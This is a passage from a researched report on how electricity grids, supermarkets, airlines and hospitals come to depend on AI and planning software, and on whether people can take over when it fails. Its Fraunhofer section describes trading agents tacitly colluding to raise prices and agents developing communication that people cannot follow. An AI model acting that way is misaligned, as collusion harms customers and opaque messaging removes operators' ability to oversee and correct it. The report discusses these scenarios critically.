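Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, simulated what happens as more of a grid's operators adopt AI. This is the RAND working paper mentioned earlier, and it adapts a game that other researchers published in 2020. The players are generators, which pay to produce power, and load aggregators, which earn money by supplying groups of customers. A generator's payoff is

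*−(cost of producing power) − λ × |power produced − power used|*

where power used includes losses on the lines, and λ is a penalty large enough that no player can ignore an imbalance. An aggregator's payoff has the same penalty, but with the benefit of consumption in place of the cost. The researchers judged the whole grid by adding up all the benefits and costs and subtracting the penalty once.

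At each step, the simulation cuts some players off from communication and selects one player to reconsider its output or consumption. If that player is still connected, it chooses among its possible actions at random, with better actions more likely:

*chance of an action = e^(T × its payoff) ÷ (sum of e^(T × payoff) over all actions)*

T sets how strongly the player favours the best action. If the payoffs of two actions differ by 3, a player with T = 1 chooses the worse one about 5% of the time, and a player with T = 2 chooses it about 0.25% of the time.

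The team modelled four advantages that AI might give an operator, and tested them one at a time:

| AI capability | How the game represents it | Result as more operators had it |
|---|---|---|
| Wider choice of actions | The player considers every action, while others consider only those near their current one | More runs fell to a worse equilibrium |
| Faster decisions | The player gets more turns | Stable |
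| More reliable communication | The player is half as likely to lose its connection | Stable |
| Better selection | The player has a higher T | Stable |

The paper tested each capability with between one and twelve players of each kind, or with six players of only one kind, and ran each combination 50 times for 1,000 steps. With a wider choice of actions, a few adopters of each kind quickly brought the grid to its best level and mostly kept it there. The paper is inconsistent about whether this took three or six of each kind. With more adopters, the grid reached its best level faster, but more runs then dropped to the worse equilibrium.

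This is because a wider choice makes rare mistakes larger. Suppose a plant is producing 300 MW. A player that can change output by only 20 MW at a time can do little damage with one bad choice, and the next player can correct it. A player that can choose any output might cut it to zero, and if the others can each move only 20 MW, recovering would take 15 good moves. Cautious players acted as a buffer. But when every player had to be cautious, the grid did less well than it did with a few wide-ranging players, though it still settled well above the worse equilibrium.

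In effect, the experiment tested whether limiting the size of each move makes a partly random system more stable. Real power plants are already limited in how fast they can change their output. In the team's version of the original game, where every player had the full range of actions, many runs fell to the same worse equilibrium and never recovered. The result does not depend on anything specific to AI. It is also not evidence about shared errors, because each player makes its random mistakes independently.

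Tapia and colleagues also acknowledge that they used one algorithm and one grid model, could not fully reproduce the results of the 2020 study, and did not model overloaded lines or cascading failures. RAND published the working paper to invite informal review, and it has not been formally peer reviewed. The paper recommends human oversight, limits on the actions AI can take, or using AI only where a mistake would do little damage. These precautions are sensible, but the simulation can't show how many AI-equipped operators a real grid could safely have.

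### Agents that respond to one another

Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) consider a wider range of problems but don't simulate them. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, a study for the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, they imagine a grid with AI agents at every level, from washing machines to trade between countries. They then reason about how the agents' reactions to one another could cause harm.

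One such problem is herding. A favourable forecast leads several trading programs to buy electricity, which raises the price. Other programs respond by buying too, and news of the rising price attracts still more buyers. Eventually the price no longer reflects the cost of generation, and a small shock can make it collapse. The study also argues that prices could become chaotic when herding programs interact with others that trade against the trend or deliberately mislead them.

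Sharing a vendor also creates a direct risk of tacit collusion. If competing companies buy their bidding software from the same supplier, the software can learn to raise their prices together without any manager agreeing to it. Darius and colleagues cite a simulation that found moderate collusion among electric-car charging companies, and allegations that shared pricing software raised rents in the United States. Both suggest that such collusion is possible, but neither is evidence that it has happened in an electricity market.

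In the study's most speculative scenario, agents develop their own ways of communicating. In one experiment it cites, agents that learned when to communicate sent 30–40% fewer messages while keeping voltage at least as stable. Darius and colleagues argue that people might not understand such messages, so an attacker could corrupt them unnoticed and cause a blackout. Each step is plausible, but they give no probabilities, and a long chain of plausible steps can still be very unlikely. They also acknowledge that human operators currently run the control centres.

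Tapia and colleagues measured a result in a grid too simple to represent a real one. Darius and colleagues describe a more realistic variety of agents but don't measure anything. Both studies are useful for deciding what to test, but neither shows that today's grids are close to these failures.

### The case for sharing

A shared model can be more accurate because its users can together pay for more data, staff and testing than any could alone. PJM ended its project on power exchanges because nobody was available to maintain the model, although it worked well. A common supplier might have kept the model running. In weather forecasting, AI ensembles trained on the same ERA5 dataset have mostly beaten the physics-based ensemble at predicting record heat and cold, so avoiding the shared data would have meant giving up better forecasts.

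Shared software can also become reliable sooner. Suppose a program has a fault that each operator would trigger about once in 1,000 days. If ten operators share the program, the first failure will come after about 100 days on average, and the vendor can then repair the fault for all ten. If each operator had its own program with its own fault, all ten would eventually have a failure.

This advantage disappears if the fault is triggered by something that affects all the operators on the same day, such as a record heatwave or a bad update. A vendor can reduce the risk from bad updates by sending each one to a single operator first. It can't stagger exposure to a heatwave in the same way, so testing on simulated extremes matters more for a shared model than for one with a single user.

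Operators can keep the shared model and add a second one that tends to make different mistakes. Suppose the shared model has a typical error of 100 MW. Averaging its forecasts with those of an equally accurate model reduces the error to 95 MW if the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.8. Averaging them with those of a worse model, with an error of 130 MW, reduces it to 90 MW if the correlation is only 0.2. An operator that chose the second model for accuracy alone would therefore end up with a less accurate combined forecast. However, operators have to estimate these correlations mostly from ordinary days, and a storm may make both models err in the same direction.

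## What has happened when planning software was unavailable?

Companies rarely switch off their planning software to see what they would lose, so the best evidence comes from unplanned outages. Most of the outages below began with an attack on ordinary software. The main exception is Southwest Airlines, where a conventional scheduling system fell behind during a storm. A learned model did not cause any of these outages and was never the only system a company lost.

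### The attack on Blue Yonder

Blue Yonder, whose customers include several competing British supermarkets, sells software that forecasts demand, orders stock, runs warehouses and plans transport. On 21 November 2024, ransomware disrupted the computers on which it ran this software for some customers. Blue Yonder's *Customer Update* (2024) says the company saw no suspicious activity in its separate service on Microsoft's public cloud.

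This separation may explain why many customers escaped the attack. The Record's *BIC, Starbucks, Morrisons continue recovery after Blue Yonder ransomware attack* reports that dozens, including the American grocer Wegmans and the brewer Carlsberg, said they were unaffected. Blue Yonder declined to say how many customers the attack did affect. Companies that share a supplier may use separate computers, so a failure at the supplier doesn't always disrupt all of them.

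Morrisons suffered the most of the companies that gave details. It used Blue Yonder's forecasting and ordering software mainly for fresh produce and chilled food, The Grocer reports. It also had to shut down its warehouse management system, so it could not see its stock of fresh food. Chief executive Rami Baitiéh told reporters this lasted four days, according to LBC (2025).

Morrisons staff switched to a manual backup, but it could not keep goods moving normally. One supplier told The Grocer that Morrisons had cancelled all its chilled orders for the day. Morrisons also warned wholesale and convenience-store customers that availability of some products might fall to 60%.

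An accurate sales forecast is of little use to a buyer who doesn't know how much stock there is. Suppose a warehouse needs 10,000 cases for tomorrow and holds either 2,000 or 6,000, but staff don't know which. The right order is 8,000 cases in the first situation and 4,000 in the second. If they compromise on 6,000, they will have 2,000 cases too few or 2,000 too many. Across hundreds of products, some will run out while others spoil. Morrisons (2025) later reported that the attack had affected its stock accuracy, availability, waste and forecasting.

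It did not explain the effect on forecasting, but one likely cause is that shortages distorted the sales records. Suppose a shop normally sells 100 cartons of milk a day but receives only 60 during the outage. It sells all 60, and the till records 60 sales. A forecasting model that moves 30% of the way towards the latest sales figure will predict 88 cartons for the next day, although customers still want 100. Staff can prevent this by marking the outage days as abnormal, if they have time.

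### What reached the shops

Some of the clearest evidence of harm comes from shopkeepers who run Morrisons Daily convenience stores. Sid Ali, who runs one in Aberdeenshire, said his stock availability fell to 40% at one point, according to Better Retailing's *Cyber hack hits Morrisons Daily stock availability*. He had no bread on the Sunday after the cyber attack and was missing one size of milk on the Tuesday.

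The attack was one of several causes. Ali said other shopkeepers blamed a storm and flooded depots. Mohammed Hafeez, in North Yorkshire, said supply had been poor for six to eight months, and a third owner's chillers kept breaking down. These shops probably had little spare stock when the attack came, so it may have done more harm than it would have in a good month.

By early December, Morrisons said its backup was working well, with gaps remaining in some supermarkets, according to Supply Chain Dive. At the end of January, more than two months after the attack, Baitiéh said availability was still below its pre-attack level, though better than a year earlier.

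Morrisons' like-for-like sales, which exclude the effect of opening and closing shops, grew by 2.1% in the 13 weeks to 26 January. Total sales were £4.0 billion, so each percentage point of growth was worth about £40 million. The attack's effect on growth is uncertain because Morrisons also had an IT failure of its own at Christmas, which disrupted deliveries and forced it to cut some prices. Morrisons was also seeking compensation from its insurers, which gave it a reason to emphasise the attack. The Independent reports like-for-like growth of 3.9% in a later quarter, so the damage to sales does not seem to have lasted.

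### How Sainsbury's and Starbucks coped

Sainsbury's had just finished introducing Blue Yonder's forecasting, store-ordering and fulfilment software for fresh, frozen and ambient (room-temperature) food. It seemed to use the supplier at least as widely as Morrisons did but reported far less trouble. It said it had avoided disruption because it had a backup (Heinzl, 2024, *Starbucks is using pens and paper to track pay after vendor hack*). Its service was working again by the following Tuesday, five days after the attack.

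Sainsbury's has not described its backup or said which of its programs ran on the computers that failed. Good preparation may explain the result, or the attack may have reached less of its software.

About 11,000 Starbucks stores in North America lost the program that hourly staff used to check their shifts and record their hours, according to ASIS International's *Starbucks, Grocers Revert to Manual Processes After Ransomware Attack*. Managers kept records with pen and paper, and the stores opened as usual.

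To meet the next payday, Starbucks paid staff for their scheduled hours, so people who had picked up extra shifts or taken leave not yet in the system received too much or too little. The scheduling app came back after nearly three weeks, according to Claims Journal's *Starbucks Restores Scheduling App Taken Down by Hack to Vendor* (2024), and the company then began reviewing the payments.

Starbucks normally writes its schedules three weeks ahead, so managers did not have to replace the program on the first day. As fewer scheduled weeks remained, Starbucks sent managers a template for planning the week of 9 December by hand.

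On 24 November, Blue Yonder could not say when it would restore its service. A week later several customers were back online, and by 12 December it had restored service to a "significant majority" of those affected. A company whose backup could last only a few days would have needed another solution before Blue Yonder recovered.

### Southwest Airlines: a solver that could not keep up

Southwest's crew-scheduling software kept running throughout the airline's operational collapse in December 2022, but it could not produce usable plans in time, so the effect on passengers was the same as if it had stopped.

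Southwest's collapse began with Winter Storm Elliott, which also caused PJM's forecasting error that week. Southwest cancelled nearly all its flights at Denver from the evening of 21 December until the morning of the 23rd, and at Chicago Midway from midday on the 22nd to the end of the 23rd. A quarter of its flight crews were based at these two airports. Crews typically work three-day assignments across the network, so a crew that could not leave Denver on the 22nd was also missing from its flights elsewhere on the 23rd and 24th.

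In *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections* (2023), Watterson, Southwest's chief operating officer, told a US Senate committee that the airline normally cancels flights in batches well before departure. As the storm spread east, Watterson said, coordination broke down and the airline cancelled flight after flight at short notice. Each cancellation changed the crew schedules, and staff could not record the changes fast enough. The software that reassigns crews needs up-to-date schedules, so it could not fill the gaps.

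The airline's chief executive, Bob Jordan, said the software was "having to solve problems that were already in the past". Staff ended up matching crews to flights with pencil and paper.

A simple calculation shows how a working solver can become useless. Suppose it takes a certain time to update the records, compute a plan and send it out, and that any relevant change during that time spoils the plan. If the changes arrive at random,

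*chance that the plan is still valid = e^(−changes per hour × hours needed)*

If making a plan takes half an hour and a change arrives every five hours, the plan will still be valid when it is finished about 90% of the time. With six changes an hour, it will be valid only 5% of the time. Halving the planning time would raise this to 22%, while reducing the changes to one an hour would raise it to 61%. In practice, a change usually spoils only part of a plan, so the decline would be less abrupt.

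To recover, Southwest decided on 26 December 2022 to cancel two-thirds of its flights for the next three days. This reduced the changes it had to manage and gave it time to move crews and aircraft to where they were needed. It returned to a full schedule on 30 December. Over the whole episode, Southwest cancelled 16,900 flights, stranding more than two million passengers, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Penalizes Southwest Airlines $140 Million for 2022 Holiday Meltdown* (2023). Southwest also paid passengers more than $600 million.

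In *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*, Murray (2023), the president of the pilots' union, told the same committee that Southwest had enough pilots but could not use them efficiently, so between 1,000 and 2,500 a day were travelling as passengers. The airline also flew 517 empty aircraft to reposition planes and crews.

Murray and the airline's managers disagree about the underlying cause. Watterson emphasised poor preparation for winter, including too little de-icing equipment at key airports, and said the crew software needed an extra function to deal with a large backlog. Jordan said it "wasn't a technology event". Murray blamed years of neglect. Southwest used one program to reroute aircraft and another to reassign crews, so the first could produce a plan for which no crew was available. In October 2021, thunderstorms in Florida had led to a similar failure that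 cost the airline $75 million.

Each side had an interest in its own version. Murray's strongest evidence is that other airlines used the same crew software during Winter Storm Elliott without trouble, which suggests the software was not the whole problem. But the comparison does not show whether Southwest's procedures were worse or the storm stranded more of its crews.

An alarm that only checked whether the software was running would not have detected this failure. ERCOT's 425-second timer is better because it checks for new solutions, but a new solution can still be based on old information. Southwest needed to know how far its crew records had fallen behind. It has since strengthened a dashboard that warns staff when the operation approaches set limits, and arranged for extra staff to help at the first sign of a backlog.

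### Food that could not leave the warehouse

In May 2025, ransomware hit Peter Green Chilled, which distributes chilled food to British supermarkets. Its lorries could still run, but the company suspended order processing, according to ITPro's *Everything we know about the Peter Green Chilled cyber attack*.

Almost a week after the attack, Wilfred Emmanuel-Jones, founder of the food brand The Black Farmer, still had no way to get his stock from the distributor's warehouses to the shops. He said he could lose up to £100,000, according to Computer Weekly's *Retail cyber attacks hit food distributor Peter Green Chilled*. Another of his deliveries was stuck at a port because the distributor was not accepting more stock. His account supports Alzuhair's point that missing records can hold up food.

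A company may also shut down its own systems to stop an attack from spreading. When Ahold Delhaize found a security problem in its American network in November 2024, it took some of its systems offline. Its supermarkets stayed open, but the Food Lion chain had missing and late deliveries, and a Stop & Shop pharmacy temporarily could not refill prescriptions. The disruption had lasted about a week when TechRadar published *US grocery stores hit by cybersecurity outage at food giant*.

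### Supermarket refrigeration in late 2026

In October and November 2026, attackers interfered with supermarket refrigeration by targeting the controllers that keep food cold, not planning software. The controllers stayed available but ran with the wrong settings. The attacks are still relevant because a supermarket that loses cold storage has far less time to switch to a fallback than one that loses its ordering program.

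On 12 October France's national cybersecurity agency confirmed that attackers had compromised controllers at many shops. The attackers switched fridges and freezers to defrost mode, and some units reached 50°C. The attack affected about 700 of France's 10,000 supermarkets, and several stores reported fires, according to UA.News' *Хакеры атаковали холодильные системы в восьми странах Европы*, which relays a report by Fortune. The agency did not give a total for the losses in its public alert.

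A second wave of attacks on 2 November affected at least 115 supermarkets in several other countries. The Swedish chain ICA reported problems at 23 stores, eight of which had to throw away food, according to TechCentral.ie's *European authorities probe ongoing attacks targeting grocery refrigerators*. Ireland's SuperValu had problems at 13 of its 223 stores, and Carrefour had problems at 15 of its 700 stores in Belgium. Most branches of these chains kept their refrigeration, so most customers could presumably still buy food nearby.

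Losses depended heavily on how soon someone noticed. At one ICA store in Stockholm, the attack began at about 2 a.m., and everything in the freezers was ruined by the time staff noticed at 5:30, according to Hindustan Times' *Cyberattack on supermarket fridges across 6 European countries, freezers reach 50°C*. During the October attack, intruders also reached cold rooms at three sites of the French blood service. The service quickly found and reversed the temperature changes, and says it lost no blood products.

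An intruder who can change a freezer's temperature may also be able to turn off its alarm, as Outlook India's *The Cold War In Europe’s Supermarkets* points out. A separate thermometer with its own alarm would be a more independent check.

The shops had different owners, but many used the same few types of controller, so this was a common-mode failure. The French agency named four product families, including two from the Danish manufacturer Danfoss. Danfoss had stopped supporting one of the affected models in 2016 and another in 2021, and by August 2025 it had released fixes for known faults in a newer series. Investigators have not published exactly how the attack worked, so it is unclear how much damage those fixes would have prevented.

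French intelligence services link the October attack to an Iranian military unit, and Iran denies involvement, according to UA.News' *France links attack on supermarket freezers to Iran*. No government had publicly blamed anyone for the November attacks at the time of that report.

### Why some disruptions lasted longer

| Case | Cause | What stopped | Fallback | Duration | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
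| Morrisons, November 2024 | Ransomware at a supplier | Warehouse system and stock figures for fresh food | Manual process | Four days without stock figures; lower availability for over two months | Empty shelves, waste, slower sales growth |
| Sainsbury's, November 2024 | Same attack | Not disclosed | Backup, not described | Up to five days | None reported |
| Starbucks, November 2024 | Same attack | Staff schedules and time records | Pen and paper; pay based on schedules | Nearly three weeks | Errors in pay |
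| Southwest, December 2022 | Storm and a backlog of changes | Timely crew reassignment | Manual matching, then mass cancellation | About nine days | 16,900 cancelled flights |
| Ahold Delhaize USA, November 2024 | Cyberattack; company took systems offline | Some deliveries, pharmacy services and online orders | Stores stayed open | At least a week | Late and missing deliveries |
| Peter Green Chilled, May 2025 | Ransomware | Order processing | Case-by-case work with clients | At least several days | Fresh stock at risk, including up to £100,000 for one client |
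| Supermarket refrigeration, October–November 2026 | Attack on controllers | Cold storage | Disconnecting units; discarding food | Hours for some stores | Spoiled food, some fires |

The length of a software outage is a poor guide to the harm it causes. Starbucks went without its program for almost three weeks and served customers normally, while Morrisons could not see its stock for four days and had shortages for months. The companies that struggled most had lost track of something physical, stock at Morrisons and crews at Southwest. Starbucks also lost records, but it could use its schedules as a rough substitute and correct the resulting pay errors later. A supermarket has no similar way to compensate for shortages after customers have left without the goods they wanted.

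Manual work is also easier when people can divide it up. Each Starbucks manager could schedule one store without knowing what managers at the other 11,000 were doing. At Southwest, a crew assigned to one flight was unavailable for another, so adding schedulers would have helped less. Southwest had to cancel flights to make the task small enough to manage.

After the software returns, a company may still have to rebuild its stock. In a simple case,

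*days to recover = days of outage × daily shortfall ÷ spare daily capacity*

Suppose a warehouse normally sends out 100 lorry-loads a day and can send at most 110. During a four-day outage it sends only 60 a day, so the shops end up 160 loads short. At ten extra loads a day, the warehouse needs 16 days to make up the shortfall. If Christmas raises daily demand to 105 loads, it can send only five extra a day, and catching up takes 32 days.

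The calculation is too pessimistic if shops run out, because lost sales leave less stock to replace. It still suggests why an outage in late November could affect shelves in January, especially at a company that already had supply problems. A warehouse's spare capacity determines how fast it can recover, although running at 91% of capacity instead of 100% looks wasteful on most days.

Other facilities can also provide the spare capacity. In July 2026 a cyberattack forced a small British power facility to close for four days. A government spokesperson told the news site Cybersecurity Dive that the wider energy system was never at risk, according to a blog post by Snyder, a weak source. Because of the N-1 rule, grid operators can replace a small generator's output from elsewhere. Emmanuel-Jones had no similar backup for the food already inside Peter Green's warehouses.

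### Forecasts lost along with everything else

Morrisons is probably the closest example of a food company losing a learned model. Blue Yonder's products use machine learning to model demand, and the attack affected Morrisons' forecasting. But Morrisons also lost its stock figures at the same time, and that loss may have mattered more.

In the earlier lettuce shop example, doubling the forecast error raised the risk of running out before each delivery from 5% to 21%. If the forecast stays good but staff have to guess how many lettuces are in the shop, with a typical error of 100 (one day's sales), the same safety stock of 33 leaves a risk of about 37%. A company that lost its learned forecasts but could still count its stock might therefore do considerably better than Morrisons did.

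However, these outages may understate the harm from losing a model that staff have relied on for years. Sainsbury's had only just finished introducing its new software, so many employees presumably remembered the previous system. The Starbucks outage was the longest here for which a company gave an end date, but it lasted less than three weeks, and managers could still write schedules by hand. None of these cases involved a company whose experienced planners had retired and whose remaining staff had never placed an order without the model.

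## Can people take over, and can the dependence be reversed?

Starbucks managers could write schedules by hand because they had weeks to do it and still knew how. In general, people can replace failed software only if

*time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until the buffer runs out*

Suppose a shop has two days' stock of milk and a delivery takes one day. If the ordering software stops, staff have a day to notice, work out how much they need and place an order. If the software keeps running but orders too little, they may not notice until the milk is running low on the second afternoon, when it is too late for a new delivery to arrive before the shop runs out.

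### From seconds to weeks

Electricity grids allow the least time. When a large power plant fails, the grid's frequency at first falls each second by

*normal frequency × missing power ÷ (2 × H × capacity of the running plants)*

The inertia constant, H, is how many seconds the energy in the plants' spinning parts could supply their full output. If a 50-hertz grid with 30,000 MW of plants running and an H of 5 seconds loses 3,000 MW, its frequency falls by 0.5 hertz a second. Protective equipment that starts disconnecting customers at 49 hertz will then act after two seconds unless other plants respond first.

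American control centres receive new data every few seconds and their operators make decisions minute by minute, according to Choi and colleagues, so a fall in frequency may be over before anyone sees it. Engineers therefore make power plants respond automatically. When ERCOT's operator controls frequency by telephone, the calls replace only the slower correction that follows this automatic response.

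Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that failures that happen within a few seconds and without warning need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. In her view, if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. Manual shutdown is an option only if the process can safely be left for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening.

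| Failure | Time available | Can people take over? |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden loss of a large power plant | About 2 seconds in the example | No |
| Voltage collapse in Spain, 2025 | 24 seconds from the first large disconnection to separation from France | No |
| No new dispatch solution in Texas | 425 seconds before stand-in instructions start | Yes, after the automatic step |
| Freezers switched to defrost | Less than 3.5 hours at one Stockholm shop | Yes, if someone notices |
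| No orders for fresh food | A day or two | Yes, if staff know the stock |
| No staff scheduling software | Up to three weeks at Starbucks | Yes |

### How automation weakens its own backup

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the operator to watch the automation and take over when it fails, but she argued that people are badly placed to do either.

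Experiments show that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Making staff write down readings does not solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. For example, ordering software could hide a failing freezer by replacing the spoiled food so promptly that the shelves stay full.

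Someone who notices a fault still has to understand it. Operators who control a plant by hand keep a mental picture of what it is doing and what it will do next. Bainbridge reports that they may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this picture. A person who has only been watching has to take over without it. ERCOT's timer allows about seven minutes, although its operators intervene throughout the day and so would already have some of the picture.

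Skill also fades without practice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with few adjustments, but one who is out of practice may overshoot and correct repeatedly, then struggle to tell whether the swings come from a fault in the process or from the corrections. Operators tend to take over when something is already wrong, which demands more skill than normal operation.

Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time relied on former manual operators, whose successors would never learn the same skills. Suppose all of a company's planners have manual experience, but 15% leave each year and their replacements never plan by hand. The share with manual experience falls to 44% after five years and 20% after ten. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

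Her paper is a short argument based on earlier studies and doesn't measure how quickly control-room skills fade. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed case studies from three fields and found the same problems, even though the technology had become faster and more reliable.

### Skill loss among doctors

Some of the most direct measurements of skill loss come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The study compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of examinations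 in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

The fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Differences between the earlier and later patients may also have affected the result. One known difference makes the fall more striking, because more of the later patients were men, who have adenomas more often. Zhou points out that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect how much they find. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of skill loss and treats this one as an early signal.

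A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The figures are the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

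| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After the AI was removed, neither group's results differed significantly from those before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped using it.

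The Norwegian trial was too small to rule out a real loss. Its results are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23% among the experienced doctors. The less experienced doctors also gained more than a year of practice during the trial, which could have hidden a loss. And since AI did not improve the experienced doctors' results, they may have relied on it too little to lose anything.

Both papers cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes moved a shorter distance when the software was on. The doctors may have been waiting for the software to direct their attention. People can also rely on a tool too little. Bainbridge describes an experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operators kept making the decisions themselves and had the extra work of checking the aid.

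### From hospitals to control rooms and warehouses

The colonoscopy figures do not transfer directly to infrastructure. A doctor with AI still guides the camera and examines the bowel every time, so the software removes only part of the practice. A planner whose software places the orders may get no practice at all, and may work that way for years instead of three months. However, a planner can look up how to calculate a lettuce order and take several hours over it, while a doctor has to spot a growth as it passes. The planner is more likely to lose unwritten knowledge, such as which grower can send extra lettuces at short notice.

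Grid operators have less time than food planners, but they have written procedures and can train on simulators. Nobody appears to have published a similar before-and-after measurement for either group. In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from seven countries, led by the American agency CISA, warned in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* that heavy reliance on AI may cause infrastructure staff to lose the manual skills they need when the AI fails. They present this as a risk to manage. The medical evidence makes it plausible but doesn't show how large it is.

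### Food that nobody can release

Even skilled staff may be unable to move food if a computer has to approve each shipment. In a scenario described by Alzuhair, the Durham doctoral candidate, loaded lorries cannot leave because their release codes fail. Within days the stock records no longer match the shelves. After about 72 hours people have to step in, but their employer has dropped its paper procedures and never trained them to override the system.

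Alzuhair gives no source for the 72 hours or for how many companies have dropped their paper procedures. Morrisons and Starbucks both had manual methods to turn to, so his description doesn't fit every large company.

His main example is the 2021 attack on the meat processor JBS, which stopped work at plants that still had animals, staff and equipment. He says some Australian farmers overrode the systems. According to D'Agostino (2022), the attack used ransomware, the plants produced nearly a quarter of US beef, and JBS paid the attackers $11 million. She also describes an attack on New Cooperative, an Iowa grain business whose network manages the feeding of millions of chickens, pigs and cows. Animals cannot go unfed for 72 hours while staff look for the paper procedures.

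Alzuhair also cites cyberattacks on American grocery chains. The incidents listed in Futurism's *Chain Gang* were all cyberattacks or data breaches, so they support his point about digital records but do not show that learned models failed. The article nevertheless presents his argument as evidence of AI's harmful spread through the food network. JBS is also an imperfect example, because the attack stopped the company from producing meat, whereas his argument concerns food that is ready to move. The chilled food stuck in Peter Green's warehouses is a better example.

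Release checks also protect customers. A pallet of chicken with no temperature record may look fine and still be unsafe, so a paper procedure has to record the temperature, batch and destination. It also has to be fast enough. Suppose a warehouse sends out 3,000 pallets a day and a trained clerk can check one every four minutes. Each clerk can check 120 in an eight-hour shift, so the warehouse needs 25 clerks. With only five, it can release 600 pallets a day, a fifth of the usual number. It would help to decide in advance which goods to release first, for example baby milk before ice cream.

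### Practising without the tool

Alzuhair recommends regular drills in overriding failed systems. CISA and its partners recommend written procedures and training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as separate sensors or what they see and hear themselves. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand briefly during every shift. She knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch it to manual control.

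Operators can practise on a simulator where manual control of the real system is too risky. Bainbridge notes that a very simple one can teach how a process behaves, and that only training for fast, accurate reactions requires an expensive, realistic one. No simulator can reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so she recommends practising general problem-solving strategies. Training staff only to follow instructions makes little sense if their job is to deal with situations the instructions don't cover.

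Published costs for such drills are hard to find, but the earlier examples allow a rough estimate. In the sandwich shop, the better forecast saved about 16 sandwiches a day, so returning to the old forecast and larger stock for one day a month would lose about 3% of that saving. On the Irish test system, the cheapest-first rule cost 1.6–7% more than the best schedule, so using it one day a month would add roughly 0.05–0.2% to annual running costs, and perhaps more on a real grid.

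A grid operator could avoid most of the risk by having staff plan a day by hand while the optimiser stays in control, then comparing the two plans. This takes little more than staff time, but it doesn't show whether staff could carry out their plan under pressure. A food company's drills should use its current stock levels, and some should also withhold the stock figures, as happened at Morrisons.

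Staff who know a drill is coming get little practice at noticing a fault. Faking computer failures is a poor solution because, as Bainbridge warns, operators will then stop trusting the computer. It is better to run a simpler forecasting model alongside the machine-learning one every day and alert staff when the two forecasts differ by an unusual amount. Daily use also shows whether the simpler model still works. But someone has to maintain it, and if both models were trained on the same mild winters, they may make the same error in a record cold spell.

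Backup equipment doesn't replace practice. The United States has about 140 primary and backup transmission control centres, according to Choi and colleagues. A second control room helps after a fire, but the staff who move there still have the same gaps in their skills.

### Could the dependence become permanent?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government as AI gradually replaces their work and decisions, and that the loss could be "effectively irreversible". The paper is not mainly about infrastructure, but its argument about competitive pressure applies there, because a company that keeps close human oversight may be slower and more expensive than rivals that do not.

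The other is "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people and companies stop investing in a skill because they expect AI to replace it. For example, a student who expects software to plan all lorry routes will choose another career, and a haulage company that expects the same will stop training planners. The company may then run short of planners before the software is good enough to replace them, which gives it even more reason to rely on the software.

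In their most extreme scenario, Kulveit and colleagues suggest that markets might stop maintaining the infrastructure and supply chains people need to survive. This would require human consumers to have lost most of their economic power to AI-driven activity. Reliance on forecasting software does not by itself lead to that outcome, so everyday dependence should be considered separately.

How hard that dependence would be to reverse varies with what has disappeared. The times below are rough judgements, not measurements.

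| What has gone | How to restore it | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Safety stock | Order more, if suppliers have it and there is space | Days to weeks |
| Older forecasting model | Reinstall it and fit it to recent data | Weeks to months |
| Paper procedures | Rewrite them and test them with staff | Months |
| Experienced planners | Hire people and train them through every season | A year or more |
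| Closed power stations | Reopen or replace them | Years |

Everything in the table could be restored, but a company may be unwilling to pay for it alone. Suppose each of five supermarket chains would have to spend £20 million a year on extra stock and planners to cope without its software. A chain that did this alone would have higher costs than its four rivals. A rule requiring all five to do it would remove that disadvantage, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies that profit from automation could use their wealth to influence the rules.

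In *Why do we need social singularity*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues' scenario includes only feedback that makes the problem worse. People also notice harm, organise and resist, as English textile workers did when they broke power looms in 1811 and 1812. Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. He also describes how sunk costs, routines and the need to coordinate can lock a society into a technology, as happened with railway gauges. That part of his argument supports Kulveit and colleagues, but both papers are theoretical.

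Infrastructure operators restore some protection after failures. After Winter Storm Elliott, PJM began committing plants earlier, and Southwest arranged for extra staff to help with scheduling backlogs. Both changes followed large, public failures and added protection around the existing software without reducing the need for it. These changes are good evidence that organisations respond to disasters, but weaker evidence that they would rebuild lost skills.

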